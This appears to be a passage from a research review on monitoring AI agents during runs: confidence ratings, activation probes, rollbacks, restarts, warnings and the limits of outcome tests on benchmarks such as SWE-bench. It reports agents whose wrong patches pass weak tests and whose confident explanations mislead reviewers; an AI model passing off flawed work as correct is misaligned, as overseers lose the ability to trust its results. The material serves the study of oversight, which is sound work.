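In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence ratings of 70 and 65. It then searched for a headmaster whose student had won a Nobel Prize (60), and then combined the clues (55). On the next step it opened the page of the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85 and later 95. A monitor that stopped the run at its lowest rating would have ended it one step before the agent opened that page.

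The researchers counted these changes by searching the logs for phrases that signal a new approach. They found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed about a quarter of the changes that human annotators had marked.

They then compared the agent's confidence just before its last switch with its confidence five steps later. Because hard questions might cause both more switching and less reliable ratings, they grouped the questions by how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded:

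| Successful attempts out of eight | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

The rise within each group makes it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the pattern, but it doesn't prove that switching is the cause. Five steps after the last switch, the agent is also closer to the end of the run and may already have found the answer. A live monitor couldn't use the pattern directly, because a switch can be identified as the last only after the run is over.

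In coding runs on Terminal-Bench, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point for the three models tested, and agents switched direction much less often than in web search, about twice per run on average. Li and colleagues suggest that early choices matter more in coding because commands leave lasting changes, while an abandoned web search leaves none. The results fit this explanation, but the scores come from different tasks, and those in Terminal-Bench may simply vary more in difficulty.

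### Restarting after completion or intervening midway

The same study compared two published ways of acting on an agent's confidence. AUQ pauses the agent midway to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence falls below 80. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish. If its final confidence is below 90, the agent starts over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

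Restarting the agent after it finished gave higher accuracy than intervening during the run, for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. This is consistent with confidence becoming reliable only at the end of a run. But timing was not the only difference, because only the restarted agent gets a fresh log and a warning against its earlier answer. The experiment therefore supports this way of restarting over this way of intervening, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from waiting.

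Restarting is also easy in these tasks because searching the web changes nothing. A second attempt at the renamed-account task, however, would have begun with two Alex Turners in the directory unless someone had first restored the old name.

### A cascade of probes

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict failure much earlier, from the agent's activations. When the agent finishes writing its action in a round, their software takes one layer's activations at the last token. A logistic regression probe converts them into a failure score. Each of the first six rounds has its own probe and threshold, together called a gate, which stops the run if the score is above the threshold.

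They tested this cascade of gates with three small models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The agents worked in TextCraft, where they follow recipes to make an item, and WebShop, where they buy a product that matches a request. Each model had 800 runs in each environment.

The user first chooses what share of the successful runs to keep, for example 90%. This is equivalent to accepting a false-alarm rate of 10% for the whole run. Setting each gate to pass 90% would not be enough, because a successful run has to pass all six. Even two gates that each pass 98% could together pass anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on whether they stop the same runs. The researchers therefore set the thresholds in stages:

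1. They score every run with probes trained on other tasks.
2. Using successful runs from a fifth of the tasks, they find thresholds that would let a given share of successful runs through each gate, with 95% confidence.
3. On another fifth of the tasks, they try 46,656 combinations of these shares. Among those that retain the target share plus a margin of two percentage points, they choose the one that saves the most tokens.
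4. They test the chosen thresholds on the remaining tasks.

If no combination retains enough successful runs, the system stops nothing.

The 95% confidence requirement limits what a small sample can support. If a gate really passes a share ρ of successful runs, the chance that it passes all n runs in a sample is ρⁿ. A perfect result on the sample therefore guarantees at most

ρ = 0.05^(1/n).

With 50 successful runs, the guarantee is 94%, so a user who wanted 95% would need more data. The same formula applies to a final check of the whole cascade on new runs. That check needs at least 149 successful runs to guarantee that the cascade keeps 98% of successes, and at least 299 to guarantee 99%.

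The table shows the share of generated tokens that the method saved, compared with letting every run finish:

| Environment | Agent's model | Six gates, 90% target | Best single gate, 90% target | Six gates, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
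| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

These figures come from a version that also used a few features of the agent's behaviour, such as error words and message length. The activations alone did about as well, but the behavioural features alone did worse. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, they saved 9.9% at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% for the activations.

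On average, the cascade kept roughly the target share of successful runs. The savings varied a lot with how the researchers divided the tasks. They were smaller in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, where Qwen-2.5-7B saved 10.7% with a 95% target. Ruan and colleagues measured savings in tokens, not time or money, and didn't test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks.

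### Whether the probes recognised failing runs or hard tasks

The claim that failure is predictable from the first round rests mainly on TextCraft, where the first probe had an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 with Qwen3-1.7B. At that point, the agent has read the task and written one action, but the environment hasn't yet responded, so the activations contain a lot of information about the task and very little about how the attempt is going.

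Ruan and colleagues did not fully control for task difficulty. They kept all the attempts at a task on the same side of each split, so a probe couldn't memorise the tasks it was tested on. But it could still learn features that hard tasks share, such as a long chain of recipes, and detect them in a new task. They report no within-task AUROC and no comparison with a predictor given only the task. Their data would allow both, since the agents made eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task.

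The target of keeping 90% of successes doesn't solve this problem either. With the two Django tasks from the previous section, a system that stopped every attempt at the hard task would still keep nine of the ten successful runs. It would meet the target without using any information about individual attempts, and the agent would never solve the hard task.

Studies that held the task fixed found little early signal of whether a run would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes performed near chance. A faulty method probably doesn't explain this result, because the same procedure scored 1.0 when the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome.

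Bulut compared early signals with a predictor based on the question rather than the model's response. For mathematics problems, it used the human difficulty rating, the topic, simple counts from the question's text and the model's identity. Its AUROC was 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding 15 measures from the model's first 512 tokens, including some based on activations, raised it to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test found no clear improvement but could have missed a moderate one.

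None of this directly refutes the first-round result, because the agents and tasks were different. Ruan and colleagues used small models, and weaker agents' failures tend to be easier to predict. One of their own results also suggests that the probes use information from the run. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. The task was the same in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from what happened in between, although the pages the agent visited may also have revealed how hard the task was. The evidence is therefore stronger for predicting failure after a few rounds than in the first, but neither kind of prediction has passed a within-task test in these environments.

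### Mistakes that a correctness probe misses

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures on problems that were too hard from failures caused by a single step. The researchers cut mathematical reasoning by two Qwen3 models at successive points and had the model continue several times from each point. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate how recoverable the attempt was at that point.

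Suppose the success rates at five points are 75%, 0%, 50%, 0% and 0%. The attempt was not lost at the second point, because the model could still succeed from the third. The researchers therefore replace each rate with the highest rate at that point or later, which gives 75%, 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%. They count the attempt as lost at the first point where this figure is 10% or below, which here is the fourth. If the figure is already that low before the model starts reasoning, the problem was too hard for it. If the figure never falls that low, the attempt was a near miss.

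A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an overall AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.78 for the 4-billion one. But at the final step of the larger model's attempts, the probe rated 81% of those ruined by a single step, and 47% of near misses, as more likely right than wrong. A probe with a good overall score can therefore still miss many failures where a timely correction would have helped.

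A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of the continuations, gave the ruined attempts lower scores than the near misses. The activations therefore contain some of the missing information, although the two probes differed in several ways besides their training labels. No single probe found the step that ruined an attempt more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning. A live probe's accuracy is also limited because whether an attempt is lost depends partly on steps the model has not yet written.

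### First steps under unreliable feedback

First-step signals can be informative when something goes wrong in the first step. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and controlled what the search tool returned. In some runs it returned the right pages, and in others it kept returning either unrelated paragraphs or wrong pages on a similar topic. Qwen2.5-7B's average answer score (F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer) was 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with no search results, and only 4.7 with unrelated paragraphs.

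The researchers then used a logistic regression to predict each run's outcome from its first step. The inputs were the word overlap between the question, search query, page title and returned text, the length of the agent's messages, and the agent's use of hedging words.

| Runs in the test | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, unrelated and similar-topic results | 0.796 | 0.849 |
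| Accurate and similar-topic results only | 0.751 | 0.763 |

Unlike a difficulty score, these predictions can use information that differs between attempts at the same question. For example, if the title of the returned page has little in common with the query, the search has probably gone wrong. But the researchers had made bad results common and persistent, so the predictor could do well by detecting which runs they had tampered with. Ordinary repeated attempts at a task may differ much less in their first step.

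The prediction failed when the agent had a chance to recover. In another set of runs, only the first search returned a wrong page, and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B's average answer score recovered to 39.1, and the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.516. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later evidence repaired the runs, so the first step no longer determined the outcome. The test design may also have contributed, because every run in this set began with a misleading page and the predictor could no longer benefit from telling good first results from bad ones.

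Agents that wrote longer first thoughts and hedged more were more likely to fail. They often sounded doubtful but kept following the misleading pages, so hedging did not mean they were treating the evidence more carefully. A monitor could use hedging as a weak warning sign, but it would have to check the next action to see whether the agent had acted on its doubt.

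## What happens when a monitor intervenes

A correct warning is only useful if someone acts on it, and acting can do harm. An intervention may rescue a failing run, but it may also spoil one that would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor had flagged the message to Mike Chen in the renamed-account run. There were five possible responses:

| Response | In the renamed-account run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
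| Warn the agent | Add a note that the conversation is with Mike Chen | The agent ignores the note or drops a sound plan |
| Undo steps | Restore the account's name and go back to before the change | Some effects are permanent |
| Restart | Begin a new attempt | The agent loses useful work or repeats the mistake |
| Stop | End the run before the 81 waiting turns | The run might have succeeded |
| Ask a person | Ask which colleague the agent should contact | The question takes up someone's time |

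To undo a step, the software has to reset both the agent's record and its environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of previous attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback, and it keeps a lesson about what went wrong. But restoring a checkpoint can't unsend a message, and Wang and colleagues warn in their study of failed multi-agent runs that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already committed, including payments.

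Asking a person a question poses little risk to the run, but the interruptions accumulate. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests that were already clear.

### Weighing rescues against disruptions

Whether intervening raises the success rate depends on five quantities:

- f is the share of runs that would fail without intervention.
- t is the monitor's recall.
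- q is its false-alarm rate.
- r is the chance that intervening rescues a flagged run that would have failed.
- d is the chance that intervening ruins a flagged run that would have succeeded.

The monitor flags a share f·t of all runs correctly, and the intervention rescues r of those. It flags a share (1 − f)·q wrongly, and the intervention ruins d of those. Therefore

change in success rate = f·t·r − (1 − f)·q·d.

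Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 runs would fail without intervention (f = 0.3). The monitor flags 240 of them (t = 0.8), and intervening rescues 48 of those (r = 0.2). It also flags 140 of the 700 runs that would have succeeded (q = 0.2), and intervening makes 56 of those fail (d = 0.4). The net loss is eight successful runs, or 0.8 percentage points, even though 63% of the flags were correct.

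With these figures, the intervention leaves the success rate unchanged when a third of runs would otherwise fail. If half would otherwise fail, the same monitor and response would raise the success rate by four percentage points.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this trade-off with a critic, a small model that predicts during a run whether the agent will fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that failure was likely.

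The researchers tried each response with raw and with calibrated critic scores, making four versions. They tested them on HotPotQA questions, GAIA (a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants) and the household tasks in ALFWorld.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without intervention | Success with intervention, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
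| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version of the intervention raised the success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1's rate fell by at least 25 points on both. The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where it failed 94% of the time without intervention.

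On HotPotQA, the losses came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. That triggered more interventions until the agent had used up its allowance.

A fuller warning did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the problem, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the generic warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved with no intervention. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

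The critic may also have been less useful than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests, because that figure pools different tasks and may partly reflect differences in their difficulty. In one test with Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 51% with interventions triggered by the critic and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random steps. The study is therefore better evidence that interruptions can do harm than that accurate prediction is of little use.

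Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic would achieve on HotPotQA by intervening only in runs that would have failed. In the formula, t is then 1 and q is 0, so the gain is f·r.

| Agent's model | Gain from rollback with perfect prediction | Gain from the better of two full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

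Dividing each gain by the failure rate shows that rollback rescued 11–18% of failing runs, while a second full run would have rescued 23–31%. The second run takes more compute, and the comparison assumes that the better of the two results is always chosen. Still, the ceiling of four to eight points applies to this kind of rollback, not to interventions in general.

### Stopping runs to save money

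Stopping a run cannot rescue it, so r is 0. Stopping flagged runs also ends those that would have succeeded, so d is 1. The success rate therefore falls by (1 − f)·q, and any benefit has to come from lower costs.

Liang and colleagues work out when stopping pays. Let g be the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, and m the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's original costs. Total spending changes by a factor of 1 − g + m, and the number of solved tasks by a factor of 1 − q. The cost per solved task therefore changes by a factor of

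(1 − g + m) ÷ (1 − q),

which is below 1 only if g is greater than m + q.

A monitor that predicts well can still raise the cost per solved task if its checks are expensive. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study. On one set of coding runs, stopping at its alarms avoided 16.0% of the agent's costs, but its checks added 44.9%, so each solved task became 34.7% more expensive. In another set, the 425 runs cost $28.44 and GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost another $33.20. StopLoss, the small monitor that Liang and colleagues trained, cost $0.44 on the same runs. It kept 99.0% of the successes and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

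The savings were larger on SWE-bench Pro, but the agents lost some of their successes. For the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. The savings aren't worth it for anyone who needs the other 40 tasks done. For the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost fell by 30.6%, and the agent kept 91.6% of its successes.

The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* was again set to stop about 5% of successful runs. It saved 14.6–20.4% of tokens across four agents, although Wang and colleagues had trained it on runs from only one of them. *Learn then Bet* (2026) reports a saving of 34.46% at a false-alarm rate of 13.64%, but its small coding agent failed most of its tasks, so there were few successful runs to stop by mistake. As with StopLoss, the baseline for these savings is finishing every run, not choosing tasks better.

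### Restarting with the old edits

Wang and colleagues also used their alarms to start a second attempt. The new run leaves out the old conversation because it might lead the agent to repeat the mistake, but the agent can still use the code edits from the stopped run. The software labels these edits as unverified and doesn't apply them automatically. The agent can inspect, apply or discard them.

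They compared this with a cold restart, which keeps nothing. The alarms were the same in both cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 25%, so only the response differed. For Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of tasks without intervention, the formula gives:

| Quantity | Old edits offered | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failing runs rescued (r) | 28.9% | 20.2% |
| Flagged sound runs lost (d) | 8.8% | 27.5% |
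| Rescued runs, as a share of all runs | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Lost runs, as a share of all runs | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Change in success rate | +5.2 points | +0.2 points |

Most of the advantage came from losing fewer sound runs. A sound run that triggers a false alarm may already contain most of a correct fix, and the second attempt can reuse it. The software also lets the first run finish its current edits before saving them. When Wang and colleagues saved the edits immediately, the share of flagged sound runs that were lost rose to 18.8%.

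The extra successes required more tokens. Offering the old edits raised total token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for cold restarts. The previous section described a similar result for web-search agents, where restarting after completion worked better than interrupting midway.

### What a warning says

The same paper tested SWE-PRM, an earlier method in which Claude Sonnet 4 reads the run and advises the agent. SWE-PRM raised the success rate of the weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, by 4.2 points but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that warnings disrupt the reasoning of strong agents. Alternatively, the advice may have contained little that the stronger agent could not work out itself.

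In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) separated the content of a warning from the interruption. They work for Failproof AI, a company that sells tools for making agents reliable. They studied failed Terminal-Bench runs and wrote rules for recurring mistakes. For example, an agent would start a server, confirm that it worked and finish, but the server would shut down when the agent's terminal session ended. If an agent tries to finish in that state, the rule triggers a warning to relaunch the server independently of the session and test it again.

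They then ran 14 relevant tasks twice under each of five conditions, in random order:

| Condition | Successful runs out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 |
| Specific instruction | 17 |
| Generic review message at the same kind of moment | 10 |
| General instruction to verify the work | 11 |
| General instruction to reconsider | 12 |

The generic message interrupted the agents about as often as the specific one but did not help, so the content of the message seems to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions is wide, from 7 to 46 points. The rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so they may help less on unfamiliar tasks.

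*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that also separates the decision to intervene from the advice. LivePlan uses fixed rules to look for problems such as repeating actions, submitting a patch without testing it, or spending more than seven steps in a row on the same phase of the work. A stronger model suggests a next step only after the rules find a problem. For the most serious problems, the software also blocks the agent's action.

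LivePlan raised success on SWE-bench Pro from 21.8% to 34.1% with DeepSeek-V3, from 13.2% to 28.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 58.0% with MiniMax-M2.5. The table compares each method with a plain run and adds up the results for the three agents:

| Method | Failed tasks rescued | Solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| New plan written after a complete run, then a rerun | 63 | 60 |
| Fixed messages when a rule fires | 68 | 44 |
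| Adviser model every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the five-step adviser's 44 losses partly to misleading advice, but those losses may be ordinary variation. Agents do not always repeat their successes, and the paper's figures for repeated plain runs imply that a second run with no advice would have lost about 45 solved tasks. Only 11 were lost with LivePlan, which is harder to explain by chance and suggests that it made successes more repeatable. *FIRE* reports a similar pattern with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rules raised the share of tasks solved on both of two attempts from 64.4% to 73.6%, but raised the share solved at least once by only 1.2 points.

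On tasks where two plain runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains were smaller, at 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. This subset leaves out tasks that the agent solves only sometimes, where advice may help most.

Agents may stop following even correct advice as a run continues. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a diagnosis of a failed run before they tried again. At first 99% of the reruns followed it, but by the fifth tool call only 71% had followed it throughout, and by the thirteenth fewer than half had. Their system therefore repeats corrections during the rerun. It eventually repaired 49 of 83 failed banking tasks with Qwen3.7-max, while retrying without a diagnosis repaired 22. The system acts only on runs already known to have failed, so it cannot spoil a successful one, but it needs an outcome check to identify the failures.

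An agent can also obey a warning and still fail. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested automatic warnings on coding agents in use at Meta. After a single warning, 91% of agents stopped the flagged behaviour and made progress within 15 steps, as judged by a model. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes agents that would have corrected themselves anyway, and it doesn't measure whether agents completed the task. In a randomised comparison of live sessions, engineers stepped in only 4.2% less often when the warnings were on. In the multi-agent runs described earlier, agents often changed what they were doing but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

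### When corrected reasoning changes the action

A monitor can also correct the reasoning before the agent acts. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two vision-language-action policies, which are models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One policy is for driving and the other is for a robot arm, and both write a short reasoning trace before each movement.

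A separate model reads the images and the unfinished reasoning trace and estimates the chance that the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate is too low, the model scores the most likely next tokens and shifts the choice towards those that make a correct trace more likely. The policy then acts on the corrected trace.

In one driving scene, the policy's reasoning gave the green light for traffic going straight as the reason to accelerate, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted correct reasoning, the policy slowed the car towards a stop. In a robot scene, the policy's reasoning included the false statement that the robot was holding a box of cream cheese. Correcting that statement hardly changed the arm's movement.

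The larger tests followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 judged 90.0% of the driving traces correct, up from 75.9%, and the collision rate on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which could be chance, so the safety benefit is limited to the difficult clips.

With corrections, the robot arm's claims about whether it was holding an object were right 90.2% of the time, up from 69.3%. Task success barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

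The robot policy's actions often did not match its reasoning. When its reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved in the stated direction only 9.0% of the time and did not noticeably move 76.1% of the time. In a test of 100 episodes, the policy succeeded in 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning. A monitor could therefore read the reasoning accurately and correct it without improving the result.

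### Deciding whether to intervene

The failure rate explains only some of the differences between these studies. The critic's interventions did slightly better where agents nearly always failed, as the formula predicts. But they lowered success on GAIA, where agents failed 53–81% of the time, and LivePlan helped an agent that solved more than half of its tasks without it. The critic told agents only that they were likely to fail, or undid a step that may have been correct. The more successful methods gave the agent a specific next step or let it keep its earlier work. The agents and tasks also differed between studies, so the best evidence comes from the restart and *FIRE* experiments, which compared different responses on the same tasks.

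Timing matters too, because agents often correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats waiting as an option and weighs the chance of self-recovery against the downside of letting the run continue. Models tend to step in too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers watched a student solve problems, and three intervened in more than 90% of trials. With full information, the teachers intervened in fewer than 3% of the cases where the student would have succeeded alone. Human teachers waited longer than the models.

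Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot that runs 50 to 100 tasks both with and without the intervention. The rescue rate R is the share of failing runs that succeed with the intervention, which equals t·r. The disruption rate D is the share of successful runs that fail with it, which equals q·d. Intervening helps if the agent's failure rate without it is above D ÷ (R + D). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, R was 12% and D was 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the pilot predicted a gain, and the intervention did improve results in the full test.

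The 56% is a rough estimate, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time solves only five or six of 50 tasks. It also counts successes the agent would not have repeated even without the intervention. Rerunning the pilot tasks without it would show how many outcomes change by chance.

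## What outcome tests miss and what they catch better

A developer with limited time can write better tests of an agent's results or set up a monitor to read its runs. The two methods catch different errors, as the four combinations of reasoning and result show:

| | Result passes | Result fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Both methods accept the run | The test is wrong or too strict, or something other than the agent's reasoning caused the failure |
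| Faulty reasoning | A lucky pass, which only a reader can catch | Both methods can catch the failure, but only a reader can find the cause |

Among the physics solutions described earlier, a perfect answer check would catch 83 of the 107 faulty ones, or 78%, and miss the 24 that had the right answer. It would raise no false alarms.

No monitor without access to the answer did better than the answer check. The best one that Yeadon and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 4% of the sound ones. But monitors can catch some of the errors that the check misses. On average, the eight monitors flagged about half of the 24 faulty solutions that it missed, so adding a typical monitor would raise the number caught from 83 to about 95. It would also flag about 45 sound solutions. At its published rates, Fable 5 would add eight or nine catches and about five false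 alarms, a much better ratio.

This comparison assumes that someone already knows the right answer. People usually give agents tasks because they don't have the answer yet, so a test has to check properties of the result instead.

### Where tests beat readers

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that tests are easy to repeat and to compare across models. Tests are also unaffected by how well the agent explains itself. Confident wording made human readers less likely to report errors, and a jury of models accepted a plausible but false argument about string length in C. Running the code on the input in question would have shown that the argument was false. Tests can also measure what the user asked for, since someone who reports a bug wants it fixed regardless of how the agent reasoned.

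Cost is a weaker argument for preferring tests than it used to be. Tests are cheap to run, but someone has to write them first, and a model can now review a code change for a few cents.

One issue in the web framework Django shows what a good test can catch. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Agents wrote 25 patches (proposed code changes) that left out this conversion, so they worked for the password "secret" but not for a password stored as a number. A reader could easily accept the faulty line because it looks normal, but a test with a numeric password fails at once.

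*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a stronger set of tests for SWE-bench Verified. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used those tests to measure how well models review code. They took 90 Django patches that had passed the benchmark's original tests. According to the stronger tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three models reviewed every patch at three effort settings. The models could read the whole repository and run their own tests, but did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch.

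| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41% recall) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (a 9% false-alarm rate). Most of the correct rejections named the defect that the stronger test checks for, so the reviewers were seldom right by accident.

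The comparison favours tests, because tests supplied most of the labels. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one of those may have been right. The study also doesn't show whether the patch author's reasoning would have helped. The results are still a reason not to replace tests with a reviewer, especially since two of the study's three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review.

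### Wrong patches that pass

The Django example also shows how tests fail. The original test tried only the password "secret", so all 25 faulty patches passed it.

Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in two stages. First, they had a model write tests for code that was related to each fix but that the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and the researchers added tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

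The one-in-five figure may be too high, because the stronger tests come partly from the reference fix and can require details that are not in the issue. Yu and colleagues found and revised such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 patches that the revised tests had rejected and judged eight of them acceptable.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate. The benchmark runs only the test files the original developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three tools failed. These failures are harder to attribute to tests that copy the reference fix, since the tests cover behaviour the projects already expected. But a project's own tests have gaps too. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django patch that passes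 because the tests check the text a function returns but not what happens when Django uses it in a web address.

Sometimes people can't tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit that compared 877 passing patches with the reference fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. People inspected 77 of those 260 and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

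Agents often write their own tests as they work, and these can repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which models fixed code with the help of generated tests, and hidden tests then judged the result:

| Model | Passed generated tests | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
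| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revising the patches helped a little. For Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but only eight more passed both sets, so most of the apparent gain wasn't real. Both models are old, so the rates may differ for current ones, but a test still can't expose an assumption shared by the person or model that wrote it.

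Maintainers may also reject a patch that passes its tests. The research group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had already merged. They rejected some patches for bugs or damage to other code, and others only for poor style. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result does not show the limits of what agents can do.

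### Failures with a hidden cause

An agent can run existing tests while it works, but the test that decides whether the task is complete usually runs at the end. In the renamed-account case, the agent had spent 81 turns waiting by then.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause either, and people can easily blame the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues noticed this while reading 29 of the hand-crafted runs in Who&When, which come from the Magentic-One system. They repeatedly saw the orchestrator, the agent in charge, crash after its model provider's content filter rejected a routine request. The surrounding software, or harness, then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

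A text search of all 58 hand-crafted runs found the crash in 26, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. None of the collection's 126 automatically generated runs had the crash. The search only matched fixed text, so the result doesn't depend on the model that annotated the study's other findings.

An outcome check would correctly reject the 25 answers, but it would count them as the agents' failures. The collection's human annotators did the same, and in 21 of the 25 runs they blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. Those labels may still be right, since an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but nobody knows whether the agents would have recovered. The hand-crafted runs tend to be the longer ones, so the crash also casts some doubt on the scores reported earlier for longer runs, because a method could lose points for naming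 the crash that ended the run.

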